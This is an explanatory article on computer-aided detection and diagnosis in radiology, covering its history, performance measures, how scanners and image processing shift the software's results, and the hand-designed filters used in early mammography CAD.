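# Computer-aided detection and diagnosis in radiology: how the systems work, how they fail and how they are tested

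## What CAD systems do and how their performance is measured

Computer-aided detection and diagnosis (CAD) is software that analyses medical images to help someone interpret them, usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images. The images are mostly X-rays, including mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and CT or MRI scans. Some CAD products mark possible abnormalities on the image. Others score a finding that the radiologist has already picked out, or move a scan that may show an emergency up the queue. In nearly all uses, a clinician still reads the image and makes the diagnosis. The software's value therefore depends on what it adds to that reading and on which of its mistakes the clinician catches.

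Computer-aided diagnosis is older than digital images. Gwilym Lodwick, a physician from Iowa, published a system in 1963 that predicted from chest X-rays whether a patient with lung cancer would be alive a year later, and in 1966 he introduced the term "computer-aided diagnosis". Lodwick looked at the films himself, scored features such as tumour size and margin sharpness, and entered only the scores into the computer, according to *Fifty years of computer analysis in chest imaging* (van Ginneken, 2017). In the 1970s researchers began to scan films into computer memory and apply sequences of filters and rules to locate the lungs, the heart, the ribs and finally abnormal regions. In the 1980s Kunio Doi's group at the University of Chicago adopted Lodwick's two steps, measuring features and then classifying them, but had the computer do both. In 1990 Chan and colleagues, also at Chicago, found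 that such a system made clinicians more accurate at spotting microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, according to *Opportunities and challenges of computer aided diagnosis in new millennium*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial product, for mammography, in 1998.

### Why radiologists miss things

A radiologist searches the image, compares it with any earlier ones, decides what each finding probably means for the patient, and writes a report for the doctor who requested the scan. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday error rate at 3–5% of reports. Studies that re-examine the old scans of people later found to be ill give much higher figures, but knowing the outcome can inflate them. In one that Brady cites, reviewers of earlier mammograms from women with breast cancer found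 signs of the cancer in 41% of cases when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did, so a good many "missed" cancers are visible mainly to someone who already knows where to look.

Radiologists overlook findings more often than they misjudge them. Brady attributes 60–80% of errors to perception (nobody noticed the abnormality) and 20–40% to interpretation (somebody noticed it and drew the wrong conclusion). Kim and Mansfield, whose classification Brady reproduces, sorted 1,269 errors from a US Army medical centre. In 42% the abnormality was visible and the radiologist did not report it. In another 22% the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking, an error called satisfaction of search. Faulty reasoning accounted for 9%. The cases came from conferences on problem cases, so they are not a random sample of errors, but they also include more missed findings than errors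 of reasoning.

Readers can miss an abnormality even after looking at it. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* describes an eye-tracking study by Samuel and colleagues in which readers' gaze had rested on about 90% of the targets they missed. Researchers in this area use a single cut-off in viewing time to separate glances too short for recognition from longer looks that end in rejection. The cut-off is crude, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, but the distinction matters for software. A mark can bring a reader back to something that never registered. If the reader has already studied the spot and dismissed it, a mark probably adds little, and an assessment of what the abnormality is might help more.

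### Four types of software

US regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR, define four types of CAD, each with its own legal requirements.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks places in an image that may be abnormal but does not offer a diagnosis. A recent example is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the FDA cleared in September 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it marks four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs.

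Computer-aided diagnosis in the narrow sense (CADx) starts from a finding and scores how likely it is to be disease, or otherwise describes it. QuantX, which the FDA authorised in 2017, works on breast MRI. The radiologist points to a lesion, and the software outlines it, measures its shape and how contrast dye enters and leaves it, and combines the measurements into one number, the QI score. It then shows the 45 most similar lesions from a reference collection of 652 whose outcomes are known. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *QuantX*, warns that the score is not a "probability of malignancy", so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of cancer.

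Combined (CADe/x) software both marks a finding and scores it. One example, FractureDetect, helps clinicians find broken bones on X-rays of twelve parts of the adult skeleton, including the ankle and wrist.

Computer-aided triage (CADt) flags a whole scan as possibly urgent so that someone reads it sooner. By the legal definition, it neither points to a location in the image nor removes any scan from the reading queue. The first product of this type, Viz.AI Contact, appeared in 2018. It analyses CT images of the brain for a blocked large vessel, a cause of stroke. According to the FDA, it sends a text message to a stroke specialist while the ordinary reading of the scan continues.

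The scheme does not cover software such as Aidoc's First Read, which drafts report text from a chest X-ray. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that First Read had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026).

### Four ways of using the output

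Radiologists can use the same type of software in different ways. CADe marks can appear before, during or after the radiologist reads the images, and the consequences of a software error depend on this timing.

In a second look, the radiologist reads the image unaided and forms an opinion before switching on the software's marks. The FDA required this order for the early products, according to *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine*. If the radiologist completes the first reading, a cancer that the software fails to mark is as likely to be found as it would have been without the software. A false mark can still waste time or lead to an unnecessary test.

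When the software is used as an aid during the read, its marks are on the screen from the start. Regulators call this concurrent reading. An Overjet product cleared in 2023 to help dentists find signs of disease around the roots of teeth has this label in Innolitics' copy of its record. Concurrent reading is quicker in principle, but the reader no longer has an opinion formed without the software to fall back on.

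An independent reader is software whose verdict counts by itself. It may replace one of two radiologists, or it may classify a scan as normal without any human reading, in which case no radiologist can catch an abnormality it misses.

A queue sorter changes only the order of reading. Someone still reads every scan, so the harm from a missed emergency is delay.

The FDA uses "triage" in two senses. Its 2022 guidance on detection software applies "computer-triage" to devices that reduce or eliminate part of a clinician's work, and gives the example of a program that identifies normal MRI scans so that nobody has to read them. Such a program acts as an independent reader. The regulation on CADt covers software that sorts the reading queue, and it excludes this use.

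### From image to mark

Software that detects lung nodules on a chest CT works in several steps. Nodules are small round spots, a few of which are cancers. The software first reduces noise in the image, adjusts the brightness values to match a reference, and separates the lungs from the ribs and heart. It then searches for candidates, usually finding many more than there are nodules, and a classifier gives each one a score. The software may also measure the diameter. The display circles the candidates whose scores pass a threshold, called the operating point, for the radiologist to see. Steps after the search can remove a false candidate, but they cannot recover a nodule that the search missed. Some products skip steps, and a CADt product may produce just one score for the whole scan.

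Engineers can build most of these steps in two ways. They can choose and code measurements such as size, contrast or roundness, known as hand-designed features, or they can train a neural network on labelled images to learn what to look for. A combined system joins trained networks with classical image processing or fixed rules. The choice affects which errors occur. A fixed rule tends to fail where its designer's assumptions fail, for instance on scans noisier than the designer expected, and an engineer can usually trace the failure to the rule. A network's failures depend on its training images and are harder to predict by reading the code.

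### Counting hits and false alarms

Most of the measures in this field are calculated from one small table. The numbers here are invented and describe 1,000 women who attend breast screening.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 899 | 900 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

In a group of 1,000 screened women, 5 have cancer, and 100 are flagged and called back, including 4 of the 5 with cancer. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader or the software flags, here 4 / 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases left unflagged, 899 / 995, or 90.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are diseased, 4 / 100, or 4%. The recall rate is the share of screened women called back, 100 / 1,000, or 10%, and the cancer detection rate is 4 per 1,000 women screened.

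A screening clinic knows its recall rate straight away and its detection rate within weeks, once the biopsies are back. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure, because if one of 900 women sent home has a missed cancer, the clinic cannot tell that day which one she is. If a doctor diagnoses her cancer before her next screening is due, it counts as an interval cancer. Interval cancers are the usual check on what screening missed, but some are fast-growing tumours that were not there at screening, and some missed cancers cause no symptoms before the next round, so they are not counted.

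Small changes in specificity affect many people. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) reports that Fenton and colleagues' study of US mammography found a specificity of 90.2% without CAD and 87.2% with it, while positive predictive value fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. If specificity in the table fell by three percentage points, about 30 more healthy women per 1,000 would be recalled. If the clinic still found the same four cancers, its positive predictive value would drop to about 3%, much as it did in Fenton's study.

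Measuring performance depends on knowing who has the disease. The evidence for this, called the reference standard, is a biopsy where there is one and otherwise follow-up or the judgement of an expert panel. It can be wrong, and a weaker standard makes every figure calculated from it less trustworthy.

### Curves

Sensitivity and specificity describe performance at a single threshold, or operating point. Lowering the threshold makes the software flag more of the diseased cases but also more of the healthy ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if three diseased cases score 0.9,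 0.6 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the diseased case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Radiologists' AUC can also be measured if they rate their suspicion on a scale. In the QuantX study, 19 radiologists read 111 breast MRI cases, first without the software and then with it, and their average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.76. The software alone reached 0.86, but on its own reference collection of lesions, so the figures are not evidence that it outperforms the readers.

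A system with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. FractureDetect, tested without a human reader on 11,970 X-rays, had a near-perfect AUC of 0.982. At its chosen operating point, it had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 89.3%, according to Innolitics, so it flagged roughly one in nine of the X-rays that showed no fracture.

Basic ROC analysis also ignores location. A program that put its only mark on healthy tissue, in a breast with a cancer somewhere else, would get credit for a hit. For software that marks locations, researchers use the free-response curve, which plots the share of true abnormalities marked against the average number of false marks per image. Muralidhar and colleagues give sensitivities of 67% to 89%, with 0.40 to 0.74 false marks per image, for commercial systems that detected breast masses in the 2000s. Since a standard screening mammogram has four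 images, that is about 1.6 to 3 false marks per woman. Some studies report false marks per image and others per patient, so a reader who overlooks the unit can be off by a factor of four.

These curves also depend on the rule for deciding whether a mark is in the right place. The FDA guidance lists several common rules. One divides the area where the mark and the abnormality overlap by the area of the mark, and another divides it by the total area the two cover together. If a mark of 1 cm² lies wholly inside a tumour of 5 cm², the first ratio is 1 and the second is 0.2. If a test requires a ratio of at least 0.5, the mark is a hit under the first rule, but under the second the tumour is missed and the mark counts as false. The FDA asks manufacturers to fix the rule before they begin the evaluation.

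### One reader or two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, which is called single reading. Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, they confer or a third radiologist decides.

The table gives a rough sense of why. If two readers each had a sensitivity of 80% and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the cancers. Real pairs miss more, because a cancer that is hard for one reader is often hard for the other. But if either reader could trigger a recall and their false alarms were unrelated, the share of healthy women recalled would rise from just under 10% to about 18%, which is the reason for the conference or the third reader.

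CAD entered breast screening largely as a cheaper substitute for the second radiologist, so whether a result favours CAD depends on what it is compared with. Fenton's study compared readers using CAD with readers not using it. Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms from 2001 to 2005, comparing a single reader using CAD with double reading, and concluded that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Muralidhar and colleagues, who were arguing for CAD, cite Gromet's review as a rebuttal of Fenton's study, but the two made different comparisons, so neither simply refutes the other.

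## How scanners and image processing change what the software sees

Other software alters an image before CAD software receives it. The scanner corrects what its detector recorded, adjusts the image for human viewing and saves it in a file with a record of the scanner's settings. The CAD software then converts the numbers in the file to the scale and pixel size that its later steps need. A radiologist would notice some of these changes, such as added grain in a CT scan, but even changes too slight to see can move a score across the operating point.

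### One film, seven scans

The clearest evidence comes from the film era. MammoReader, a mammography product that the FDA approved in 2002, needed a digitiser to turn each film into a digital image. The software always produced the same marks from the same digital image, so the manufacturer could measure how much the digitiser alone affected the marks. The manufacturer took 60 cases in which the software had marked a cancer and redigitised the films twice on each of three digitisers.

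In an average rerun, the software lost about 5.6% of its earlier detections and gained 5.7% that it had missed the first time, according to the FDA's summary in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*. A detection here means a cancer marked in one view of the breast. Most of the cancers were visible in two views, so the chance of getting the same result for a whole case was higher, at 97.5%. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between runs, and because the gains and losses cancelled out, comparing only the totals would not have revealed the individual changes. The test left out cancers that the software had missed in every view the first time, so it cannot show how often a new scan would have let the software detect one.

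The threshold probably explains most of this. A little extra noise can push a cancer that scores just above the threshold below it, so the software no longer marks it, while one that scores far above is still marked. Digital detectors have since replaced film and digitisers, but their images go through much heavier processing.

### Raw and processed mammograms

A digital mammography machine first corrects for dead detector elements and uneven sensitivity, producing a "for processing" image. Its range of brightness is far wider than the eye can distinguish, so the maker's software compresses the range, raises local contrast and often sharpens edges or suppresses noise. The radiologist reads the resulting "for presentation" image. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) notes that each maker keeps its processing proprietary, offers several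 settings and may change them with an update.

Image processing can alter the features that separate cancer from harmless tissue. A tumour's edge usually looks fuzzy or spiky and a cyst's looks sharp, but sharpening or blurring the image makes the two look more alike. This directly changes a hand-designed measure of edge sharpness. It may also change a trained network's score, but only testing can show by how much.

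CAD companies mostly build their products on processed images, because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones for long. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) argue for training on raw images, which may hold more information and change less when a manufacturer updates its processing. Current machines can export both types, and Siemens Healthineers' *MAMMOMAT B.brilliant VA11 DICOM Conformance Statement* (2025) lists both for one model. But hospitals would have to start storing the raw files and send them to the software by a separate route, while radiologists kept reading the processed ones.

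### The file and its header

Scanners save images in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). Each file holds the pixel values and a header, a list of numbered entries called tags that record the machine's model, its software version, the X-ray exposure and whether the image is raw or processed ("for presentation"). *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022), an edition of the standard published by the trade association NEMA, defines the raw and processed labels but does not cover the quality of the displayed image, so two files labelled "for presentation" can look quite different.

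Headers also vary despite the standard, because manufacturers may add private tags and store equivalent settings in different places. Mackenzie and colleagues report that Hologic puts its image-processing settings in one private tag, which grew from 11 separate values in early software to 145 in recent versions. They often found strings of letters and numbers with no key to explain them.

### Turning stored numbers into densities

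CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units (HU), a fixed scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Many files store only positive numbers, so the scanner shifts the values and records in the header how to convert them back, as Kitware's *DICOM Rescale Intercept / Rescale Slope and ITK* explains. The formula is HU = slope × stored value + intercept. A sample header in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.17 2024c* (2024) has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024, so a stored value of 1,064 means 40 HU, typical of soft tissue, and 24 means −1,000 HU, or air.

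The same header gives a suggested display window with a centre of 40 and a width of 400. With these settings, the viewer spreads its greys between −160 and 240 HU and shows everything below −160 HU as black, including nearly all of the lung. A radiologist sees this at once and switches to a lung window. Changing the window does not change the stored values. A mistake with the intercept would be much harder to spot, because a CAD product that ignored it would treat air as 24 HU, close to soft tissue, while the scan on the radiologist's screen looked normal.

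Mammograms have no comparable scale. Their grey values depend on the manufacturer's processing, so a CAD product has to rescale them by its own rule.

Products also resample images, calculating new pixels at the spacing the network needs. Resampling cannot restore detail that the scanner never recorded, so 1 mm slices calculated from 5 mm slices contain no more information than the originals. The radiologist does not normally see the resampled copy.

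### Slice thickness

The value of each pixel in a CT slice is an average over the slice's full thickness. Suppose a solid nodule 3 mm across measures 40 HU and the lung around it −850 HU. A 1 mm slice through the middle of the nodule gives 40 HU. A 5 mm slice that contains the whole nodule averages 3 mm of nodule with 2 mm of lung and gives −316 HU. If the nodule lies half in one 5 mm slice and half in the next, each gives −583 HU. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) reports that AVIEW LCS, a commercial lung product, uses a cut-off of −450 HU to outline solid nodules. The nodule would fall below that cut-off in both slices, so the software would not outline it.

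Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, simulated thicker slices on 21 scans with 126 nodules and ran a publicly available research network on them. The network found 45.2% of the nodules in the original scans, 41.3% with 3 mm slices and 26.2% with 5 mm slices. Extra noise, added to imitate lower X-ray doses, reduced detection by only three or four percentage points. The sample is small and the network was weak even on the original scans, but Mao and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. They tested AVIEW LCS on 300 screening scans, and its sensitivity fell only from 77.5% with 1 mm slices to 74.8% with 2 mm slices. Sensitivity seems to fall seriously only when slices are thicker than about 3 mm, which a radiologist would recognise as coarse.

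### The reconstruction kernel

A CT scanner calculates its slices from X-ray measurements taken all around the body, using a filter called a kernel. A soft kernel suppresses noise but blurs fine detail, while a sharp kernel keeps the detail but amplifies the noise. One scan can yield several sets of images, and radiologists switch between them with little trouble. In Mao and colleagues' study, radiologists searched for nodules on images made with a medium-soft kernel and measured them on images made with a sharp one.

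AVIEW LCS performed much worse. Mao and colleagues tested whether the software could identify scans containing a "risk-dominant" nodule, the uncalcified nodule with the largest solid part, which determines what happens to the patient next. Two radiologists agreed that 111 of the 300 scans had one. The software identified 86 of these (77.5%) on the medium-soft kernel and 35 (31.5%) on the sharp kernel.

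The software found almost as many of the 111 nodules on the sharp kernel (91) as on the medium-soft one (97), and the difference could be chance. In 58 of the 76 scans that it missed on the sharp kernel, it had found the nodule but labelled it calcified. Calcium usually indicates a harmless nodule, so the software dropped it from consideration. This probably happened because the product searches with trained networks but sorts nodules by type using measurements of brightness and texture, which a sharp kernel changes. The study did not test this explanation. The comparison also somewhat favours the medium-soft kernel, because the radiologists used that kernel to decide each nodule's type and had no biopsies to confirm their decisions.

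Kernels affect measurements as well. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) compared soft and sharp images made from the same scans, again with a research network. The measured diameter of 155 nodules changed by 0.27 mm on average. Even a change this small can matter, because guidelines from the Fleischner Society, a group of chest specialists, set follow-up by size, with cut-offs at 6 and 8 mm. Eight nodules (5.2%) crossed a cut-off because of the kernel alone, some upwards and some downwards. In a larger set, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm did so. The network's confidence that it had found a nodule did not change significantly, so it could not be used to spot the problem. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* found that thicker slices also made volume measurements less accurate,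 and that a lung kernel with a small field of view exaggerated the volume of faint nodules.

### One product on three mammography machines

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the mammography machine affects a commercial product. The researchers ran 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme in 2022 and 2023 through iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100. They chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the machines together and then for each machine separately.

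| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers, including interval cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
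| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity of two radiologists | 83.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

At the shared threshold, the software flagged 18.6% of all mammograms, but the rate differed between the machines. It missed 16 of the 115 cancers that the radiologists had found at screening, and 12 of those 16 were on Philips images. Among these cancers, the median score was 28 on Philips images and about 75 on the other two machines. Age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery did not explain the low scores. The two radiologists found 94.3% of the cancers on the Philips images, so the images were usable for human readers.

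Separate thresholds cut the share of flagged mammograms by almost a third, to 12.7%, but the software still missed 8 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips machine. Changing the threshold does not change how the software ranks the images, and it ranked too many cancers on Philips images among the healthy cases. Blum and colleagues suspect that the training data included few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that most of the roughly six million training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company has not published the details, and image quality or Philips's own processing could also explain the missed cancers.

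The study simulated the software's use, so nobody acted on the scores. It treated the software as the sole decision-maker, although iCAD intends it as an aid during reading, and assumed that every flagged cancer would be found. The radiologists have an advantage in the comparison because they had detected most of the counted cancers themselves. Only 35 of the cancers were imaged on the Philips machine, so the 95% confidence interval for the 65.7% sensitivity is wide, from 47.8% to 80.9%. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which tends to inflate the results. The difference in scores is much more certain than the difference in sensitivity because it is based on thousands of images per machine.

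The difference between scanners also matters for radiologists who see the scores. A score of 20 is unremarkable on a Siemens image, where a quarter of mammograms score 21 or more, but on a Philips image three quarters score 6 or less. A radiologist who reads images from both machines and learns what a 20 means on one will misjudge it on the other.

### Settings and upgrades

Mammography systems differ in their software and settings as well as their make. Between January 2023 and February 2024, Mackenzie and colleagues collected header data from 498 systems of seven models, most of them in the UK's breast screening programme. Each model ran between two and seven versions of the workstation software and had between three and ten image-processing versions or settings. Five screening units used Fujifilm machines, and no two of these units had the same processing settings. Dose also varied, and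 a higher dose reduces noise in the image. On Siemens machines it ranged from 80% to 150% of the maker's standard, and only about a third ran at the standard level.

Settings also change over time. One physics department tested a separate set of 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at once. One version stayed in use for ten years, and others for only a year or two. All the data came from images of a plastic test object. The audit shows how much variety a product will encounter in one country, but it can't show how much that variety affects the product because it recorded settings without running any CAD software.

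In Scotland, a software upgrade to mammography machines caused a jump in the recall rate of Mia, a commercial AI product. Researchers ran Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women from 2016 to 2019, taken by NHS Grampian's screening service on five Hologic machines of the same model. With the threshold that the vendor had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women. After the vendor recalculated the threshold on local images, the researchers noticed that the recall rate had jumped on four of the machines, at a different date on each. The image headers showed that Hologic's software had changed from version 1.7 to 1.8 on those dates.

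Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it, although Mia itself had not changed. The first radiologist's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range, and Mackenzie and colleagues describe the change in the images as hardly visible to the eye. Mia's rate jumped on each machine after that machine was upgraded, so a change in the women attending is an unlikely cause. Setting a separate threshold for each software version lowered the overall recall rate to 13.0%, and Mia still flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening. A new machine model from the same maker can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, reports that Google's system recalled 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one.

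### What the software can refuse, and what passes unnoticed

A CAD product can check images before analysing them and reject those outside its limits. Google's system, for example, excludes mammograms smaller than 3,000 × 2,000 pixels, examinations with missing or extra views, and women with breast implants. In a UK dataset of 39,890 women, Goldring and colleagues found that 7.6% did not have exactly the four standard images, because of earlier surgery, repeated exposures or breasts too large for one image. The Swiss study excluded 4,256 examinations because one site's machine was incompatible with ProFound AI until September 2023, and another 485 because the software could not process them. Performance figures leave such women out, and in practice radiologists have to read their images without the software.

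Some software limits take effect without warning the reader. AVIEW LCS ignores anything larger than 30,000 mm³ to avoid false marks, so in Mao and colleagues' study it did not mark a lesion of nearly 40,000 mm³, more than 4 cm across. A radiologist would be very unlikely to miss a mass of that size, but the software would have missed it if used as an independent reader.

Checks that rely on the header can fail because its tags may be missing or imprecise. Goldring and colleagues examined 7,134 mammograms that showed an implant or another medical device, and only 40.9% carried the tag for a breast implant. Some of the devices were not implants, so the tag is more reliable than that figure suggests, but a product that used it to screen out implants would still miss many. The kernel tag can also fail to distinguish between reconstruction methods. Soliman examined scans of a test object that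 the scanner had reconstructed by two different methods, and the tag was "STANDARD" for both.

A valid image from an unfamiliar machine is harder to detect because nothing is wrong with the file. ProFound AI was licensed for all three Swiss machines and returned an ordinary-looking score for every Philips mammogram it processed. The screening programme and its radiologists did not know that scores differed by machine until the researchers compared them. In Scotland, the header recorded the new software version, but somebody had to think to check it.

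Software could also check the pixels themselves. Soliman took four simple measurements from each CT scan, covering noise, sharpness, the balance of fine and coarse detail, and how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Together, these measurements distinguished soft from sharp kernels with an AUC of about 0.95 on patients' scans. Such a check could warn that a scan differs from those used to test a product, but someone would still need to find out whether the difference affects the product's results.

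## Detection with hand-designed filters and features

The first commercial CADe products searched mammograms mainly with filters, measurements and rules that engineers chose and coded. R2 Technology's ImageChecker reached the US market in 1998, and Intelligent Systems Software's MammoReader received approval in January 2002. With both products, radiologists read the mammogram themselves first, then used the software for a second look.

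Both makers kept their code private, but patents from the period give many of the numerical settings. Nishikawa, Giger and Doi described a University of Chicago method for finding groups of microcalcifications in *Method for computer-aided detection of clustered microcalcifications from digital mammograms*. Hologic's *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), the manual for a later version of the product, lists their patent among those that protect the product. Qualia Computing, whose related patents later passed to iCAD, patented a rival method in *Method and system for automated detection of clustered microcalcifications from digital mammograms* (2001).

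### Finding the breast

ImageChecker's scanner turned each film into an image of about 6,000 × 6,000 pixels, and the software took roughly four minutes to process one woman's four images (Hardin, 1999, *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*). Films also show labels and sometimes a bright border, which the software has to discard before it searches for disease.

Qualia's method makes a coarse copy of the image by keeping every eighth pixel in each direction, which cuts the data 64-fold. It picks the brighter half of the image, starts from the brightest pixel there and grows a region outwards, adding each neighbouring pixel whose contrast is below a set limit. If the region is smaller than 50 pixels, the starting point was probably a label, so the software moves the search area towards the edge of the image and tries again. It does this up to three times before switching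 to the other half. The result is a mask, a map with 1 for breast and 0 for everything else.

The software later deletes every candidate outside the mask, so if the mask cuts off a strip of breast, the software misses any cancer in that strip. A developer who displays the mask over the image will see the mistake immediately.

### Enhancing bright specks

Microcalcifications are 0.1 to 1 mm across and average 0.3 mm (Sampat, Markey and Bovik, 2005, *Computer-Aided Detection and Diagnosis in Mammography*). They appear as bright dots, but dense breast tissue is also bright, so the software first has to subtract the background. Otherwise, a simple brightness threshold would pick up large areas of normal gland.

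A common tool is the difference-of-Gaussians filter. It blurs the image lightly, blurs it again heavily, and subtracts the second result from the first. At a distance r from its centre, the filter has the weight

DoG(r) = (1 / 2πσ₁²) · exp(−r² / 2σ₁²) − (1 / 2πσ₂²) · exp(−r² / 2σ₂²)

where σ₁ sets the width of the light blur and σ₂ the width of the heavy one. In smooth tissue with a brightness of 100, both blurs give 100 and the difference is 0. At a small speck, the light blur might give 130 and the heavy one 105, which leaves 25.

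A top-hat filter does the same job in another way. It replaces each pixel with the lowest value in its neighbourhood, then replaces each of the new values with the highest one nearby. This pair of operations, called an opening, wipes out any bright object narrower than the neighbourhood. Subtracting the opened image from the original leaves only the narrow objects:

top-hat = image − opening(image)

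In the pixel row 100, 101, 102, 150, 104, 105, 106, the 150 is a bright speck on a steadily sloping background that continues past both ends. An opening with a neighbourhood three pixels wide lowers the speck to 104 and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The top-hat result is therefore 46 at the speck and 0 elsewhere, despite the slope.

Both filters respond to anything bright of about the right width, so they cannot distinguish calcium from a spike of noise or a place where two thin strands of tissue cross.

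### Thresholds and their order

The filtered image still contains far too many bright pixels. Nishikawa and colleagues keep the brightest 2%. On an image of 4 million pixels that means 80,000, whether or not the woman has any calcifications, so a healthy breast also enters the next step with plenty of material for false candidates. The method then removes signals only a pixel or two in size, which are mostly noise, and applies a local threshold to the rest:

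T = μ + kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the pixels in a surrounding square of 5.1 × 5.1 mm, and k usually lies between 2.8 and 4.2. Suppose k is 3.5 and the mean is 500. In smooth tissue with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold is 535, and a speck with a value of 550 passes. In mottled tissue with a standard deviation of 20, the threshold rises to 570 and the same speck fails. The formula therefore reduces false alarms in mottled tissue but misses faint calcifications there.

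The order of these steps affects what the software finds. The local threshold trims the edges of specks, so a size filter applied afterwards would delete some real calcifications made too small by the trimming. Nishikawa and colleagues therefore apply the size filter first.

Qualia's developers wrote the form of the rule themselves and used a genetic algorithm to choose the numbers in it, such as k. A genetic algorithm is a program that tries many combinations of settings, keeps the best and recombines them. Theirs used example images, rewarding settings that found true clusters and penalising those that produced false ones.

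### Counting specks into clusters

Single calcifications are common and usually harmless, but a group of them can be an early sign of cancer. The Chicago method therefore shrinks each speck to a single pixel and slides a square of 3.2 × 3.2 mm across the image. The software keeps the specks wherever the square contains three or more.

ImageChecker's counting rule changed over the years. Hardin described three or more bright points within an area about 2.5 mm wide. In the 2008 version, according to Hologic, a cluster needs three or more specks, each at least 0.15 mm across and within 3 mm of another. Three such specks in a row, each 2.9 mm from the next, satisfy the 2008 rule but span 5.8 mm, which is too wide for the area Hardin described. The 2008 rule also allows long chains of specks, such as calcium along the wall of an artery. This probably contributes to ImageChecker sometimes marking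 calcified arteries, which Hologic lists among the harmless structures it marks.

ImageChecker marks a group of specks only if it contains at least three, with an exception for two specks that have striking contrast or shape. A cancer that shows only two faint specks therefore gets no mark. Lowering the minimum to two would catch such cancers but would also mark a great many harmless pairs.

By 2008 ImageChecker had replaced its hand-designed filter for finding individual specks with a shift-invariant neural network, which applies the same learned weights at every position in the image. A second network then weighed more than a dozen features of each group, including contrast, shape and size. ImageChecker combined these networks with a coded counting rule and caps, although people now often cite it as the typical product of the era before deep learning.

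### Dense regions and radiating lines

Masses are harder to find than calcifications. They range from a few millimetres to several centimetres, and many are hardly brighter than the normal tissue around them. In one study that Sampat and colleagues cite, Polakowski and colleagues used a difference-of-Gaussians filter matched to masses about 1 cm across. It found 92% of the masses, with 8.4 false candidates per image. Measurements of size, contrast, roundness and texture then cut the false candidates to 1.8 per image without losing any more masses.

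A filter matched to one size detects other sizes poorly. In the middle of a uniform mass much wider than the heavy blur, both blurs give the same value, so the filter returns zero. Hologic warns in its manual that ImageChecker is less sensitive to masses more than 2.5 cm in diameter. The manual gives no reason, but a search tuned to smaller masses would have this weakness.

Many cancers also send out thin lines, or spicules, into the surrounding tissue. Kegelmeyer and colleagues, whose method Sampat and colleagues describe, detected them by measuring the direction of the edges around each pixel. Normal breast tissue runs mostly from the nipple towards the chest, so most edges point the same way. Around a spiculated mass they point in all directions. The researchers counted the edges in each of 256 direction bins within a window 4 cm wide, then calculated the standard deviation of the counts:

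ALOE = √[ Σ (hₙ − h̄)² / 255 ]

where hₙ is the count in bin n and h̄ is the average count. A low value suggests spicules. With only four bins, and a divisor of 3 instead of 255, counts of 70, 10, 10 and 10 give a value of 30, while counts of 25 in every bin give 0.

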